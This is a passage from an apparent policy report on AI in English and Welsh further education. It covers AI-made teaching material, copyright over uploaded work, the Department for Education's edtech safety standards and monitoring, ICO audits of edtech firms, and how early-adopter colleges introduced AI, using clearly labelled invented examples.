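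The main argument for binding rules is that learners have little power over how AI is used to mark their work. Aled did not choose the marking tool, cannot test it and may not know that it exists. If his college ignores a guideline, he has little to appeal to, but he can use a legal right to an explanation or a human review. Binding rules also put pressure on suppliers. A single college is unlikely to persuade a company to publish its error rates for second-language writers, but a company that must document its testing to sell anywhere in the EU has a strong reason to do that testing.

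The EU's list is probably too broad where it covers low-stakes practice, since a wrong mark in a vocabulary quiz does little harm. But voluntary guidance seems too weak for admissions and final grades, where one error can delay somebody by a year. England already has a binding rule for marks that count towards regulated qualifications, and it is short enough for a tutor to remember. The rule leaves mock exams to the college's judgement, so a college that repeats Coleg Gwent's trial should publish the size of the errors as well as the averages.

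## Teaching material made with AI, and who owns what is uploaded

Ofqual bans the use of AI as the only marker, but no equivalent rule applies to teaching. A college can have AI write and read aloud the slides for a whole course without telling the learners. In 2025, apprentices on a coding course at the University of Staffordshire objected to being taught in roughly this way.

### The coding course at Staffordshire

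The learners were on a government-funded apprenticeship, and at least one was changing career in midlife. The course counts as further education, although a university ran it, because it was part of an apprenticeship. The University of Staffordshire (2026) says it is one of the UK's five largest apprenticeship providers, with more than 6,300 apprentices since 2015.

*The Guardian* first reported the story, and other outlets retold it. *College Students Furious When Their Course Is Taught by AI* (Wilkins) reports that the 41 learners noticed inconsistent American spelling, odd file names and a lot of generic, superficial information. Gizchina's *Some UK universities are using "AI teachers" to deliver lessons* adds that some slides referred to US laws for no reason. In one video, the narrator's accent suddenly became Spanish, then changed back.

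The newspaper also ran some of the material through two AI detectors, and both suggested that AI had written parts of it. This is the weakest evidence, for the same reasons that a detector result is weak evidence when a college uses it against a learner. The accent that changes in the middle of a lesson is much stronger evidence.

Accounts differ on how much the teaching relied on AI. Wilkins writes that a language model did most of the teaching for two years, while Digital Watch's *AI teaching leaves Staffordshire students frustrated* refers to large portions of a coding course. The second description is safer, because a human lecturer was present for at least some classes. In one class, a learner called James asked the lecturer to stop using the slides, saying everyone knew AI had made them.

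A student representative said they had already complained, and the university had replied that teachers were free to use different tools. Another learner estimated that perhaps 5% of the content was useful. The university promised a final class with human lecturers, but it kept using AI and maintained that this supported academic standards. One class at the end of a course is a poor remedy for apprentices who needed the earlier lessons to follow the later ones.

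In spring 2026, the university announced that Ofsted had judged its apprenticeship curriculum and teaching to be of a "strong standard". The announcement singles out policing, paramedic science and nursing, and does not mention the complaints. The Department for Education's *University of Staffordshire* page reports that 77.8% of the university's apprentices completed their course and passed in 2023/24, compared with 60.5% nationally. But that figure covers 1,040 people, so a provider could have one bad module for 41 learners and still look excellent.

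### What the apprentices objected to

The learners had to work out for themselves that AI had made the material. This damaged trust and meant they did not know which mistakes to look for. A learner who knows that a chatbot wrote a slide on computer misuse has a reason to check which country's law it describes.

The poor quality of the slides was a separate problem. The US laws would still have been irrelevant if the apprentices had been told about the AI. A lecturer can also write vague, repetitive slides without AI, and learners would be right to complain about those too.

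James also objected to a double standard: "If we handed in stuff that was AI-generated, we would be kicked out". The university's rules required learners to produce the final work themselves, while another policy set out a framework for academics "leveraging AI automation". As with AI marking, the university could answer that only learners have to show what they can do through their work. That answer is weaker if no expert has properly checked the slide, because the lecturer's expertise is much of what a course offers.

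In the United States, similar complaints are partly about money. The Boston Globe's *The professors are using ChatGPT, and some students aren’t happy about it* describes students who object that they are paying for human teaching, in one case more than $8,000 for a class, and could consult an algorithm for free. English apprentices do not pay tuition fees, so they lose time instead, and a refund would not help them. James feared he had "used up two years" on a course done as cheaply as possible, and did not feel able to restart his career again.

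### The case for AI-made material

The Department for Education's 2023 policy paper *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* argues that AI can reduce teachers' workload and free up time for teaching. This is a serious argument in further education, where one tutor may teach several units from different awarding bodies. A carefully checked AI draft could well be better than a set of slides from eight years ago. Some learners in Wales told Estyn that AI helped their teachers produce clearer explanations and more engaging resources, though one said it depended very much on how well the teacher understood AI.

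Craig and Douglas, of the law firm Muckle, note that the Department admits that evidence on the benefits of generative AI is still limited. Under the Department's 2023 paper, the person who produced a document and their organisation remain responsible for its quality. Staffordshire's reply that teachers could use various tools was therefore inadequate, since the learners were also asking whether the lessons were any good.

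### Telling learners what AI did

The UK does not require anyone to label AI-generated content, according to the government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most respondents to the government's consultation supported labelling in principle, but many wanted firmer rules for wholly AI-generated content than for AI-assisted work. That distinction suits teaching, because learners have good reason to want to know that AI wrote a safety demonstration but gain little from being told that a tutor used it to correct punctuation.

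In disclosing its own AI use, Estyn lists specific tasks, such as structuring sections and producing infographics, and explains who checked the results. This is a useful model for tutors, who could write a single line such as "AI drafted these slides from the course specification, and I checked the regulations on 3 March." Learners would find out almost nothing from a notice on every document that it "may contain AI content".

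Tutors may still be reluctant to disclose their use of AI, because an "AI" label can prejudice readers. But learners who discover it on their own are likely to react worse than if the tutor had told them.

A provider also has to know whether its material contains AI-generated content. Concrete (2025), the student newspaper at the University of East Anglia, reports that such content appeared in compulsory training about sexual assault and harassment. The explanation given was that the software used to make the video had generated it. One student said the content made a mockery of people who had experienced assault and overshadowed the work staff had done. It has since been removed. For a subject like this, somebody should watch the finished video before learners see it.

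### Errors and stereotypes

The American laws in the Staffordshire slides are a predictable mistake. The Department's 2023 paper warns that a tool may not have been trained on the English curriculum, and American material is plentiful online. Such a mistake may only confuse students in a coding course, but it could be dangerous in an electrical course, because black usually marks a live wire in American buildings but marked the neutral wire in older British ones.

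Nobody seems to have measured how often AI-made vocational material contains errors. Even in computing, researchers have largely overlooked the ethics of such material. Mak, Clear and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Ethical and Societal Impacts of Generative AI*, reviewed research on university computing courses and kept 293 papers. They excluded the studies about teaching resources because none explicitly discussed ethical or social effects. One earlier review they describe identified errors in generated content as a risk to learning.

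Researchers and journalists have measured stereotypes more often. In 2023, Bloomberg used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make hundreds of pictures of people in each of 14 jobs. Women appeared in about 3% of the pictures of judges, although about a third of American judges were women. That model is now old, so a college should test the tool it uses. A tutor could ask for 20 plumbers and 20 nursery workers and count the men and women. Many vocational courses already struggle to recruit one sex or the other, and slides that show every plumber as a man will not help plumbing courses recruit women.

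Estyn found that learners' awareness of bias varied considerably. One learner had noticed that the wording of a question can skew the answer "without you realising". A tutor who asks for "a typical care worker" can also get a skewed result without realising, if they do not look at it closely.

### Who owns the work

Learners usually own the copyright in their coursework, and the Department's 2023 paper suggests that copyright covers almost anything beyond multiple-choice answers. A college must not let an AI company train on this work without the owner's permission, unless a copyright exception applies. The Department expects a parent or guardian to give that permission for learners under 18, although a 17-year-old can normally exercise their own data protection rights.

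According to the Department for Education's *Generative AI* standards for educational products, the employer probably owns what a teacher creates in the course of their job. A tutor who leaves model training switched on in a personal AI account may therefore be giving away lesson plans that belong to the college. Further education also has many self-employed tutors, who may own their materials unless their contracts provide otherwise.

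The ownership of AI-made slides is less certain. Since 1988, UK law has protected computer-generated works that have no human author, but the government proposes to remove this protection. Work that a person creates with AI's help would still be protected. If the change goes ahead, a college that lets AI write an entire course may be unable to stop a competitor from copying it.

### A portfolio, a textbook chapter and an employer's manual

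Suppose a tutor wants AI to check a joinery apprentice's portfolio against the assessment criteria. The portfolio contains photographs, drawings, a written reflection and a supervisor's statement. The University of Bath's *Staff guidance on the ethical and legal use of GenAI* warns that uploading students' work without permission can infringe copyright. A contract that bars the AI provider from training on the work does not remove this problem, because the upload itself makes a copy.

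The apprentice's permission may not be enough either, because the firm may own drawings made as part of the job, and the apprentice didn't write the supervisor's statement. The photographs may also show a customer's home. The tutor could avoid most of these problems by uploading only the written reflection, with the apprentice's agreement, and checking the rest herself.

Another tutor scans a textbook chapter on food hygiene and asks for a simpler version for second-language learners. Learning on Screen's *AI and copyright in education* warns that pasting in a whole chapter can infringe copyright, even to get a summary. Fair dealing, which allows limited copying for purposes such as teaching, may apply in some cases but not all. A college's photocopying licence may not cover AI tools, so the college should check its terms. A separate exception allows accessible copies for disabled people.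 It might cover a copy for a dyslexic learner, but not one for a learner who only finds English difficult.

Copyright protects the author's wording, not the facts, so the tutor could write her own notes on storing raw meat and ask the chatbot to simplify them. This takes longer than scanning a chapter. Asking the chatbot to explain food hygiene would be quicker, but she would have to check every temperature it gave.

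The employer's manual is the riskiest of the three. An engineering apprentice photographs 30 pages about servicing a machine and asks a chatbot to turn them into revision questions. The machine's manufacturer may own the copyright, and the employer may have promised to keep the contents secret. In that case, the employer cannot give permission on its own. A college that checks only for privacy risks would miss this problem, because the manual contains no personal data.

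Geldards' *What schools and colleges need to know about generative AI* advises staff to be careful with confidential information and to check whether they may upload third-party material. The advice concerns schools' and colleges' own information, but an apprentice has more to lose than a tutor. An employer could treat uploading its documents as misconduct, and an apprentice who loses the job may also lose the training place. The college should agree with each employer at the start which documents apprentices may use and in which tools. For revision questions, a published manual for a similar machine would often work as well.

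### UK law on copyright and AI training

In the UK, copying protected work to train a commercial model still requires a licence, according to Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026). Faegre Drinker (2026) also advise that unlicensed copying during training infringes copyright unless an exception applies. The main existing exception, section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, allows text and data mining for non-commercial research. It would not cover a company that uses learners' essays to improve a product it sells.

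The government had preferred a broader exception that would have let companies train AI on protected work unless the owner opted out. Its consultation received 11,520 responses, and most respondents rejected the idea. In March 2026 the government dropped that preference but did not choose a replacement. It wants more evidence before it changes the law.

The government's report does not resolve the legal disputes over whether and how training infringes copyright (DLA Piper, 2026). A large part of the difficulty is that developers often train their models in countries with more permissive laws. In its case against Stability AI, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in the UK. In 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's argument that the finished model was an infringing copy. Getty took that point to the Court of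 Appeal in November 2026, but Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* cautions against expecting a complete answer.

New legislation does not look imminent. In a letter of 13 October, Caroline Dinenage, chair of the committee responsible for culture and media, asked which minister was now in charge of the subject (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She also asked about progress on labelling AI content and about a delayed consultation on digital replicas of people's voices and faces. A college that wants to clone a tutor's voice for its videos should get the tutor's clear agreement without waiting for that consultation.

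### Creative learners' objections

Some creative learners object to AI even where a college has the right licences. The learner who told Estyn that AI "steals from artists" also called it "harmful and poisonous to the creative industries". Another learner found it useful but felt uncomfortable using it for creative work. A court ruling on whether training AI counts as theft would not settle the moral question. An illustration student may reasonably think it unfair for a company to profit from artists' work without paying them, even if the company trained its model in a country where this is legal.

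These learners may also be among the artists affected. A student who has posted drawings online for years generally cannot find out whether a developer used them. In *Protect creators' rights*, a parliamentary petition with more than 10,000 signatures, Phelan asked the government to make developers disclose the copyrighted works they train on. The government replied in August 2026 that it would look at best practice on transparency, which is much weaker than a legal duty to disclose.

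Some learners also told Estyn that they worried about jobs in the creative and digital industries and wanted to discuss this in their courses. A design tutor could ask the class to compare image generators' terms and training sources before anyone uses one, then let learners complete the same brief with or without AI. Those who choose not to use AI would need enough time to do the work by hand.

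## England's safety standards for educational AI products

A college that lets learners choose whether to use AI still has to decide which products to offer them. In England, the Department for Education lists what a generative AI product should do to be safe in education. It first issued the list in January 2025 as "expectations", then renamed them standards in January 2026 and added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation.

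The standards are mainly for companies that develop educational technology (edtech) or supply it to schools and colleges. The Department for Education suggests that colleges may also use them to assess products. The company that deals with the college is responsible for meeting the standards, even when only the developer of the underlying model can do the work. A small firm that sells an AI tutor built on OpenAI's model would therefore need assurances from OpenAI.

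Chantler-Hicks, in *AI used in schools should ‘detect signs of learner distress’*, reports that the standards are non-statutory, so a supplier that ignores them does not in itself break the law. Much of the privacy section repeats legal duties that apply anyway. A college can make the rest of the standards enforceable by writing them into its contract with the supplier.

The 2025 version of the standards set outcomes and left suppliers to decide how to reach them. The new version gives much more specific instructions, such as to avoid phrases like "I think" that make software sound like a person. The Department for Education also now applies its filtering rules to "learner-facing" products, where in 2025 it applied them to "child-facing" ones. A 50-year-old on a bookkeeping course is a learner, so rules written with children in mind now appear to cover products for adults.

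Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, explains that many of the changes reflect discussions with more than 1,000 school pupils. Davies also suspects that many tools already in schools do not meet the new sections. General-purpose chatbots probably don't, since they readily write "I think" and usually give a complete answer when asked for one.

### The privacy standards

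The Department for Education expects suppliers to give users a clear privacy notice at regular intervals, in language and formats that suit their age. The notice should explain what data the product collects and why, how the supplier stores and shares it, which country the data goes to, and what law allows this. Repeating the notice is sensible, but matching it to age is not enough for a 40-year-old who is learning to read English.

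Suppliers should also carry out a DPIA during development and keep it up to date throughout the product's life. This goes further than the law, which puts that duty on the controller, normally the college. The college could build its own DPIA on the supplier's.

The standard on controllers and processors is vaguer. Each party should be able to fulfil its responsibilities, in proportion to the data it handles, "without overburdening the other". A college could reasonably read this as requiring a supplier to help when a learner asks for a copy of their chats, but the supplier could equally object that searching five years of logs is a burden.

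Suppliers must also comply with data protection law and the ICO's codes, including its Children's code. According to the ICO's *The Children's code and education technologies (edtech)*, that code applies to online services that children are likely to get for themselves, on the web or from an app store. It does not cover services aimed only at adults.

Suppliers should not use personal data for commercial purposes, including training models, "without confirmation of appropriate lawful basis". This allows a supplier to train on personal data if it has a lawful basis for doing so. The ICO advises that public task, the usual basis for a college's teaching, is unlikely to fit a supplier's own purposes, so the supplier would probably rely on legitimate interests instead. The department's separate copyright standard requires the owner's permission for commercial use, but copyright may not protect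 something as short as a learner's one-line question. A college that wants no training on its learners' data should prohibit it in the contract.

### What the log would hold

The privacy section is meant to limit the use of learners' data, but other sections require products to collect a great deal of it. Products for learners should record prompts and responses, and alert the college's safeguarding lead to signs of harm. They should also report to teachers how often learners hand over their thinking to the system, which the department calls cognitive offloading. Teachers should also receive figures on how long each user spends on the product and how personal or emotional their conversations are.

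Suppose Leah, 17, and Daniel, 40, take the same bookkeeping course and use an AI tutor that follows these standards. After a month, the tutor might hold the following records, which are made up for this example.

| What the product records | Leah, 17 | Daniel, 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses | Questions about VAT, then "no one would notice if I stopped turning up" | Questions about VAT, then "my depression tablets make it hard to concentrate" |
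| Cognitive offloading | 3 instances | 22 instances, mostly dictated answers that he pasted in |
| Personal and emotional engagement | High | High |
| Time spent | 5 hours, mostly in the afternoon | 14 hours, nearly all after 10 pm since his shifts changed |
| Alerts to the safeguarding lead | One, for her remark | Two, for late-night use and the mention of depression |

The department wants the engagement report to leave out what learners wrote. This partly protects Daniel's privacy, but a tutor who sees "high" beside his name may start guessing what is wrong. The report also doesn't help the tutor tell his case from Leah's. The product still holds the learners' original words, because it has to record prompts and responses.

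The offloading figure could also mislead the tutor. The department lists pasting text into an answer box as a sign that a learner wants the system to do the work, but Daniel is dyslexic and dictates his answers into his phone before pasting them in. A tutor who already suspected him of using AI in coursework might take the 22 instances as confirmation.

The department tells suppliers to store only the minimum they need for monitoring and safeguarding, restrict access to authorised staff, and not use the information for anything else. Under those rules, the college should not use Daniel's emotional engagement record in a malpractice case. But the monitoring requires so much information that even the minimum is a detailed record of a learner's month. The college would need to decide how long to keep that record, and learners would need to know about it before they typed anything.

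### Alerts and privacy

The case for an alert is strong for Leah because her remark may mean that she is bored with VAT or that she is thinking about suicide. Somebody who knows her can find out which the next day, but only if somebody sees the remark. In the Department for Education's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*, Bridget Phillipson pointed to high-profile cases that suggested a link between unregulated chatbots and self-harm.

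Blocking harmful content would not have helped, because Leah did not ask for any. Powell's *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone* sets out the UK Safer Internet Centre's argument that filters cannot deal with every risk, and that schools also need monitoring, clear policies and trained staff. In *Narrowing the digital divide in schools and colleges*, the Department for Education includes filtering and monitoring among the core standards it wants all schools and colleges to meet by 2030.

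The main argument against monitoring is that learners may stop confiding in the product, or stop using it. They could open personal chatbot accounts instead, where the college would receive no alerts and the provider might train on what they wrote. Monitoring can also expose things that learners have good reason to keep private. If a 17-year-old mentions her girlfriend to an AI tutor, the product may record a personal disclosure, and a well-meaning member of staff who rings home about it could out her to her parents.

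False alarms are another problem. Suppose six of a college's 3,000 learners are in serious danger in a given week. A system that spots five of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce about 35 alerts, 30 of them false. A safeguarding team might well accept that to reach five people in danger. If the system wrongly flagged 5%, there would be about 150 false alerts, and staff could easily start skimming them. A college should ask the supplier for these rates before it turns the alerts on.

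The college should also decide who reads the alerts. If Leah writes at 1 a.m. on a Saturday, the safeguarding lead may not see the alert until Monday. The department expects the product to direct her to human help, and that message should include a crisis line that is open at that hour. It should not imply that someone at the college is reading as she writes.

Alerts about suicide or abuse are easier to defend than routine reports on how emotional every learner's conversations are, because an alert gives a trained person a reason to act. A bookkeeping tutor who receives a monthly engagement score gets information about learners' private lives that they have no particular use for and probably aren't trained to interpret.

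### Which rules suit adults

Many of the standards make sense for learners of any age. Adults also need secure, properly tested products and evidence for suppliers' claims. The manipulation section forbids flattery, pressure to keep using a product, and advertisements mixed into teaching, all of which can manipulate adults too. If Daniel tells the AI tutor that he wants to kill himself, it should direct him to help, just as it should for Leah.

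Monitoring Daniel's mental health all term is much harder to justify. The standards refer suppliers to a paragraph of the Data Protection Act 2018 that allows some use of special category data to safeguard children. The paragraph also covers adults, but only those whose care and support needs leave them unable to protect themselves from harm. Taking antidepressants does not normally put someone in that position, so the college would need another legal condition to routinely analyse what he writes about his health.

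Default time limits could do an adult learner like Daniel more harm than good. The department wants limits that learners cannot bypass, and only a teacher or administrator could restart a session. This might protect a teenager from using a chatbot half the night. But Daniel works until nine, and if the product locks him out at eleven on the Sunday before a deadline, no teacher will be there to let him back in. For adults, a reminder to take a break would be enough.

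The rules on offloading respond to a reasonable worry that AI products will "spoon feed" learners rather than "encourage" them, as Phillipson put it. The department expects products to start with hints and show a full solution only after the learner has made a genuine attempt. But psychologists have found that beginners often learn more from studying worked examples than from struggling with problems. An adult returning to maths after 20 years may need to see a worked example first. The department allows exceptions in some cases, such as reviewing prior knowledge, so a college could ask the supplier for a setting that lets tutors control when full solutions appear.

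English classes for migrants would have difficulty following the rules on personal topics. The department tells suppliers that prompts should stay tied to the learning task and not draw out personal disclosures, but beginners often practise by describing their home and family. A learner who writes "My brother is in Khartoum and I am sad" has done the exercise well, but the monitoring could report her for it. The standards make an exception for role play in language practice, but it covers only whether the software may act as a character.

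A college could set different levels of monitoring by age. The department already expects filtering to vary with age and need, and administrators to be able to give users different permissions. But when Leah turns 18 in November, the college would have to decide whether to switch off alerts it thought necessary a week earlier. Age is also a poor guide for some adults with learning disabilities, who may need more protection than she does.

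Most adults could choose whether their tutor sees reports on their use. Consent can work as long as refusing doesn't disadvantage them. Some would probably welcome the reports, particularly if they could see their own figures first.

### The ICO's audits of edtech companies

Suppliers have often been unclear about what they may do with learners' data. The ICO's *Edtech examined* (2026) reports on audits in 2024 and 2025 of 28 companies whose products are widely used in British primary and secondary schools. The companies included makers of classroom apps, safeguarding tools and management information systems, which hold records such as attendance.

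The companies, which the ICO did not name, took part voluntarily. A firm with a lot to hide could have refused, so the results may well be better than the industry average. The ICO still made 596 recommendations, about 21 for each company. Turner reports in *ICO Finds Widespread Failings in How Edtech Firms Handle Children’s Data* that the companies accepted 98% of them.

Almost 70% of the companies had failed to recognise when they became controllers. Government Technology's *ICO warns edtech providers over data protection* reports that many described themselves as processors acting on a school's instructions, but also used children's information for their own purposes, which Turner said included product development, analytics and AI. Schools Week's *Ed tech companies used pupil data without telling schools* reports that nearly three-quarters could not prove that their additional uses were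 fair.

A college might buy attendance software under a contract that names the supplier as a processor. If the supplier uses three years of registers to build a product that predicts who will drop out, it becomes a controller for that use. The supplier then needs its own lawful basis and has to tell the learners. The college cannot tell them because it does not know about the new use.

Almost 90% of the companies also had incomplete records of how they processed data, according to Leiu's *ICO spotlight on Edtech*. Freeths' *The ICO's edtech audit* describes privacy notices that were vague or out of date. A supplier without a full record of its own processing would struggle to write the privacy notice that the department expects.

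Some of the risk came from subcontractors. Government Technology reports that some subcontractors' terms allowed them to keep children's data for training AI. The ICO had received no evidence of harm to children. This is only partly reassuring, because a family that does not know a company has reused its child's data is unlikely to complain.

The audits did not cover further education. Mills & Reeve's *Edtech* (2026) suggests that some of the findings may apply to it. This seems right because colleges also rely on suppliers for attendance, safeguarding and learning platforms. The ICO's negotiations with the developers of large AI models do not cover these suppliers. A college could ask each supplier to list every purpose of its own for which it uses learners' data, and every subcontractor that receives the data, though a supplier that answers "none" very quickly may not have checked.

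### The proposed certification scheme

The ICO's findings prompted the government to propose a certification scheme for edtech. During an earlier debate on the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, the government had said only that it would "consider consulting" on certifying generative AI tools, according to the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation (*UK government declines to introduce edtech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*).

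*Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'* (Lucas, 2026) reports that a government-funded pilot found most of the claims suppliers made about their products' benefits impossible to substantiate. *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'* (Kenney, 2026) reported the government's plan on 8 October, when it was still unclear what the standards would be or whether companies would have to take part.

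The department opened a consultation on 10 November 2026, which closes on 4 February 2027. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the department would run the scheme itself and that certification would focus on whether products meet safety requirements. A certificate would therefore not show that learners learn more with a product. Joining could become a legal requirement if too few companies join voluntarily, so the timing depends largely on how suppliers respond.

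The proposals cover management information systems, filtering tools, AI tutors and platforms for special educational needs. Products would have to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children", according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026).

The scheme may not work for colleges. The department has presented it as help for schools, and the aim of preventing developmental harm to children does not fit a product for adult apprentices. A college might still benefit if it buys the same product as a local school. A training provider that teaches only adults has less to gain, and could be worse off if suppliers applied children's time limits to every customer to keep their certificate. The consultation gives colleges and adult providers a chance to ask for separate adult settings.

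The government's position on chatbots is also hard to follow. Tes' *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (2026) reports that Paul Waugh, an education minister, said on 3 November that the government was working on a code of practice for edtech. Two weeks later, he told Parliament that schools should not use AI chatbots, according to Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026). But the department's standards list chatbots and personal tutors as an educational use, and the scheme would certify AI tutors. Waugh may have meant only general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which many colleges already supply.

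Suppliers have mostly welcomed the standards. RM Technology (2026) accepts that developers share responsibility for safety with schools, and offers to help schools audit their tools. In *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards*, the tutoring company Third Space Learning assesses its own AI tutor against all 13 sections of the standards. The assessment gives buyers useful questions to ask, but the company has an obvious incentive to rate its own product favourably.

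5Rights Foundation's *ICO audit confirms serious concerns about children’s data in education technology* calls the ICO's findings concerning but unsurprising, and argues for stronger safeguards. The EDDS Institute, which has audited ten edtech platforms, told Parliament in written evidence that existing checks rely on suppliers' documents and do not test whether products work safely in practice. It wants independent audits of how systems behave.

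The choice between testing products and reviewing suppliers' paperwork is probably the most important in the design of the scheme. A supplier can write an excellent policy on learners in distress for a product that fails to detect half of them. Testers could discover this by sending the product a few hundred messages, some in the broken English or teenage slang that learners use. But tests cost more than paperwork, and the department would have to repeat them whenever a supplier changed the underlying model, which may happen several times a year. If the fees were high, small companies that make tools for trades such as bricklaying might give up on certification, leaving colleges with general products from large companies.

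The standards are still open to interpretation. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites people to submit imagined examples of AI products and conversations, which the university and the department will use to show what the standards mean in practice. A learner like Daniel would make a good example, because a supplier that follows the rules exactly would report him twice in a month for working late and explaining why he was tired.

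## How early-adopter colleges brought AI in

A college could use a certificate to judge whether a product is safe enough to buy, but not to decide who should use it or for what. Some English colleges began making those decisions within months of ChatGPT's launch. In January and February 2025, Ofsted interviewed leaders at 21 schools, school trusts and colleges that had adopted AI early. Only five of the 21 were further education providers: four colleges and a group that also teaches higher education.

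The Department for Education commissioned the study to find out how these leaders had introduced AI, not whether it worked. Ofsted found them through government recommendations, its own contacts and other interviewees. It defined early adopters as those that had supported staff in using generative AI for at least 12 months, although one of the schools had started only the previous summer.

### Champions, trials and approved tools

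Most of the providers had an "AI champion", usually a teacher with an interest in technology who persuaded managers and reassured colleagues. At one FE college, the lead practitioner for e-learning booked 30 minutes with the principal to demonstrate ChatGPT and stayed for an hour and a half. Some nearby colleges had banned AI, but this principal saw using it as a skill learners would need at work.

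The champion then trained each department with examples from its own subject. For healthcare staff, the champion showed how ChatGPT could help learners write or adapt patients' care plans. This is a good exercise if the patient is invented, but entering a real patient's details could be a data breach. Ofsted does not report whether the champion used real or invented patients.

AI champions who teach can start from what a colleague needs help with, which an IT department may not know. But someone whose job is to spread enthusiasm for AI is badly placed to report that a tool isn't working, so a college could ask another member of staff to collect complaints.

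Leaders usually started with small trials. One school trust blocked staff access to AI while a working group tested several products, then gave everyone the chosen product. It also tracked the use of each tool and surveyed students and teachers twice a year. Other leaders let staff explore more freely.

Many providers kept a list of approved tools. At one college, the teaching, IT and data protection teams held a monthly ethics meeting to decide on requests for new ones. Larger providers also brought data, IT and curriculum managers together to lead their work on AI. This is sensible because assessing a quiz tool means checking both whether it teaches anything and where it sends the answers, and an IT manager or a tutor working alone may miss one of these. But when decisions are made monthly, a tutor who needs a new tool that week may have to wait too long.

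Many leaders updated their policies as often as every month. One college principal told Ofsted that "anybody who's telling you they've got a strategy is lying to you". Frequent updates help a college keep up with new products and terms, but a tutor who read the policy in September may be breaking it by January without knowing it.

Welsh colleges have set up similar arrangements. According to Estyn, Coleg Cambria has a head of AI, groups that test tools, AI "bootcamps" for staff and its own champions. Estyn credits the college's approach with "measurable improvement" but gives no measurements. Estyn says it is too early to show any effect on teaching and learning at The College Merthyr Tydfil.

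### A pre-mortem for an enquiry chatbot

One school headteacher told Ofsted about a "pre-mortem", in which senior staff pretended their AI project had already failed and worked back to the causes. They imagined that pupils might use AI to cheat, type inappropriate content into it or copy out its answers, and they changed the plan to prevent these problems.

All three causes were things pupils did. In the head's account, nobody imagined a teacher pasting a confidential report into the AI, or the AI being wrong. A pre-mortem covers only the failures that someone in the room thinks of, so it matters who is invited.

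Coleg y Cymoedd in south Wales has a chatbot that answers applicants' enquiries in English and Welsh. About 46% of enquiries arrive outside office hours. Estyn reports that the chatbot has reduced pressure on staff, but does not report how often its answers are right.

Suppose another college plans to launch a similar chatbot in August. It invites an admissions officer, a receptionist, the data protection officer, a tutor who teaches English to migrants, and two learners who enrolled last year. The chair asks them to imagine that it is December and the college has just switched the chatbot off. Before anyone speaks, they each spend five minutes writing down what went wrong, so that the group doesn't simply adopt the principal's theory. They might produce a list like this one.

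| What went wrong | How it started | What to change before launch |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot told a woman her course was free, and the college billed her £900 | It could still read last year's fees page | Remove old pages, and send questions about a person's own fees to staff |
| It advised a man with epilepsy not to apply for welding | Nobody had tested questions about health | Stop it from judging who is suitable |
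| A 16-year-old wrote at 11 p.m. that he had nowhere to sleep, and it sent him the prospectus | Testers asked only about courses | Test messages from people in distress, and show emergency contacts |
| The supplier still held thousands of chats, some about illness or immigration | Nobody set a deletion date | Agree a short retention period, and ask applicants to leave out private details |
| Managers heard about all this from a parent | Their monthly report only counted chats | Name someone to read a sample every week |

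The number of chats could even have made the failure look like success, because people who get a useless answer often ask again. If the chatbot answered 1,000 enquiries a week and got 3% of them wrong, it would mislead 30 people. If the same share of enquiries came out of hours as at Coleg y Cymoedd, about 14 of those people would be asking while the office was closed. A random sample of 50 chats each week would include at least one wrong answer in nearly four weeks out of five, so the person checking the sample would probably spot a problem within a fortnight.

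The group could also agree when to switch the chatbot off, for instance if the sample contains a wrong answer about money or eligibility two weeks in a row. This is easier to agree in June than in September, when admissions staff have come to depend on the chatbot. If nobody has time to read 50 chats a week, the college could limit the chatbot to questions about term dates and opening hours, or not launch it.

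### Is doing nothing the biggest risk?

The title of Ofsted's report, *'The biggest risk is doing nothing'*, quotes the head of an independent school, who also warned against "assuming that you can just continue as is". The quotation is one person's opinion, not a finding. Ofsted interviewed only providers that had adopted AI, so it could not compare them with any that had not. The leaders it interviewed were all enthusiastic, and Ofsted acknowledges that it did not hear from ordinary teachers or learners.

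Few of these leaders had decided what would count as success. Most relied on feedback from staff and students or tracked how much staff used the tools. Some gave pupils short quizzes, but these could not separate the effect of AI from that of good teaching. One school leader avoided firm measures because they might discourage staff from experimenting. Avoiding them is reasonable for the first term but harder to defend once a college is paying for licences every year.

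Ofsted's literature review found little reliable evidence that AI improves what learners achieve. It cites one trial in which ChatGPT cut teachers' planning time by 31%, or 25 minutes a week. Most teachers would welcome that time, but a college could do without the saving for a year while it chose a product carefully.

The review also shows how hard it is to check AI-assisted work. AI produced the first draft, people rewrote it, and outside experts commented on the final report. Despite these checks, the published report misstates which uses of AI count as high-risk under EU law. Readers cannot tell from the text whether the AI or a person introduced the mistake.

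The head's warning is much more convincing if "doing nothing" means ignoring the AI that people already use. A college that ignores it in effect lets each person choose their own tools. The college could deal with most of this problem by supplying one approved tool, keeping learners' data out of personal accounts and explaining the rules. It could then turn down every other product. Ofsted does not specifically expect colleges to use AI, so refusing a product should not in itself count against a college at inspection.

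Some learners lose out when a college waits to adopt AI. One college in the study used AI to translate slides and make Arabic glossaries for Syrian students whose tutors were not language teachers. Another turned lesson materials into ten-minute podcasts for young carers who had missed classes. These learners might otherwise have had no help. But Ofsted warns that shortcuts like these may not teach the whole lesson, so the second college would need to check whether the carers learned what their classmates did.

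Another headteacher accepted that whoever tries AI first will make mistakes, and put pupils' safety at the centre of the school's plans. Many of those mistakes will affect pupils and learners, which is a good reason to consult them before a trial begins.

### Ready answers and local context

Jennings and Brett could see more closely how staff use AI because they could read the staff's conversations with it. They ran four workshops for the Gatsby Foundation in the first half of 2025, in which college leaders, teachers and support staff used a customised version of ChatGPT to imagine how their work might change over the next two to ten years. Participants answered the chatbot's questions about their roles and problems, and it then generated short scenarios for them to question and revise.

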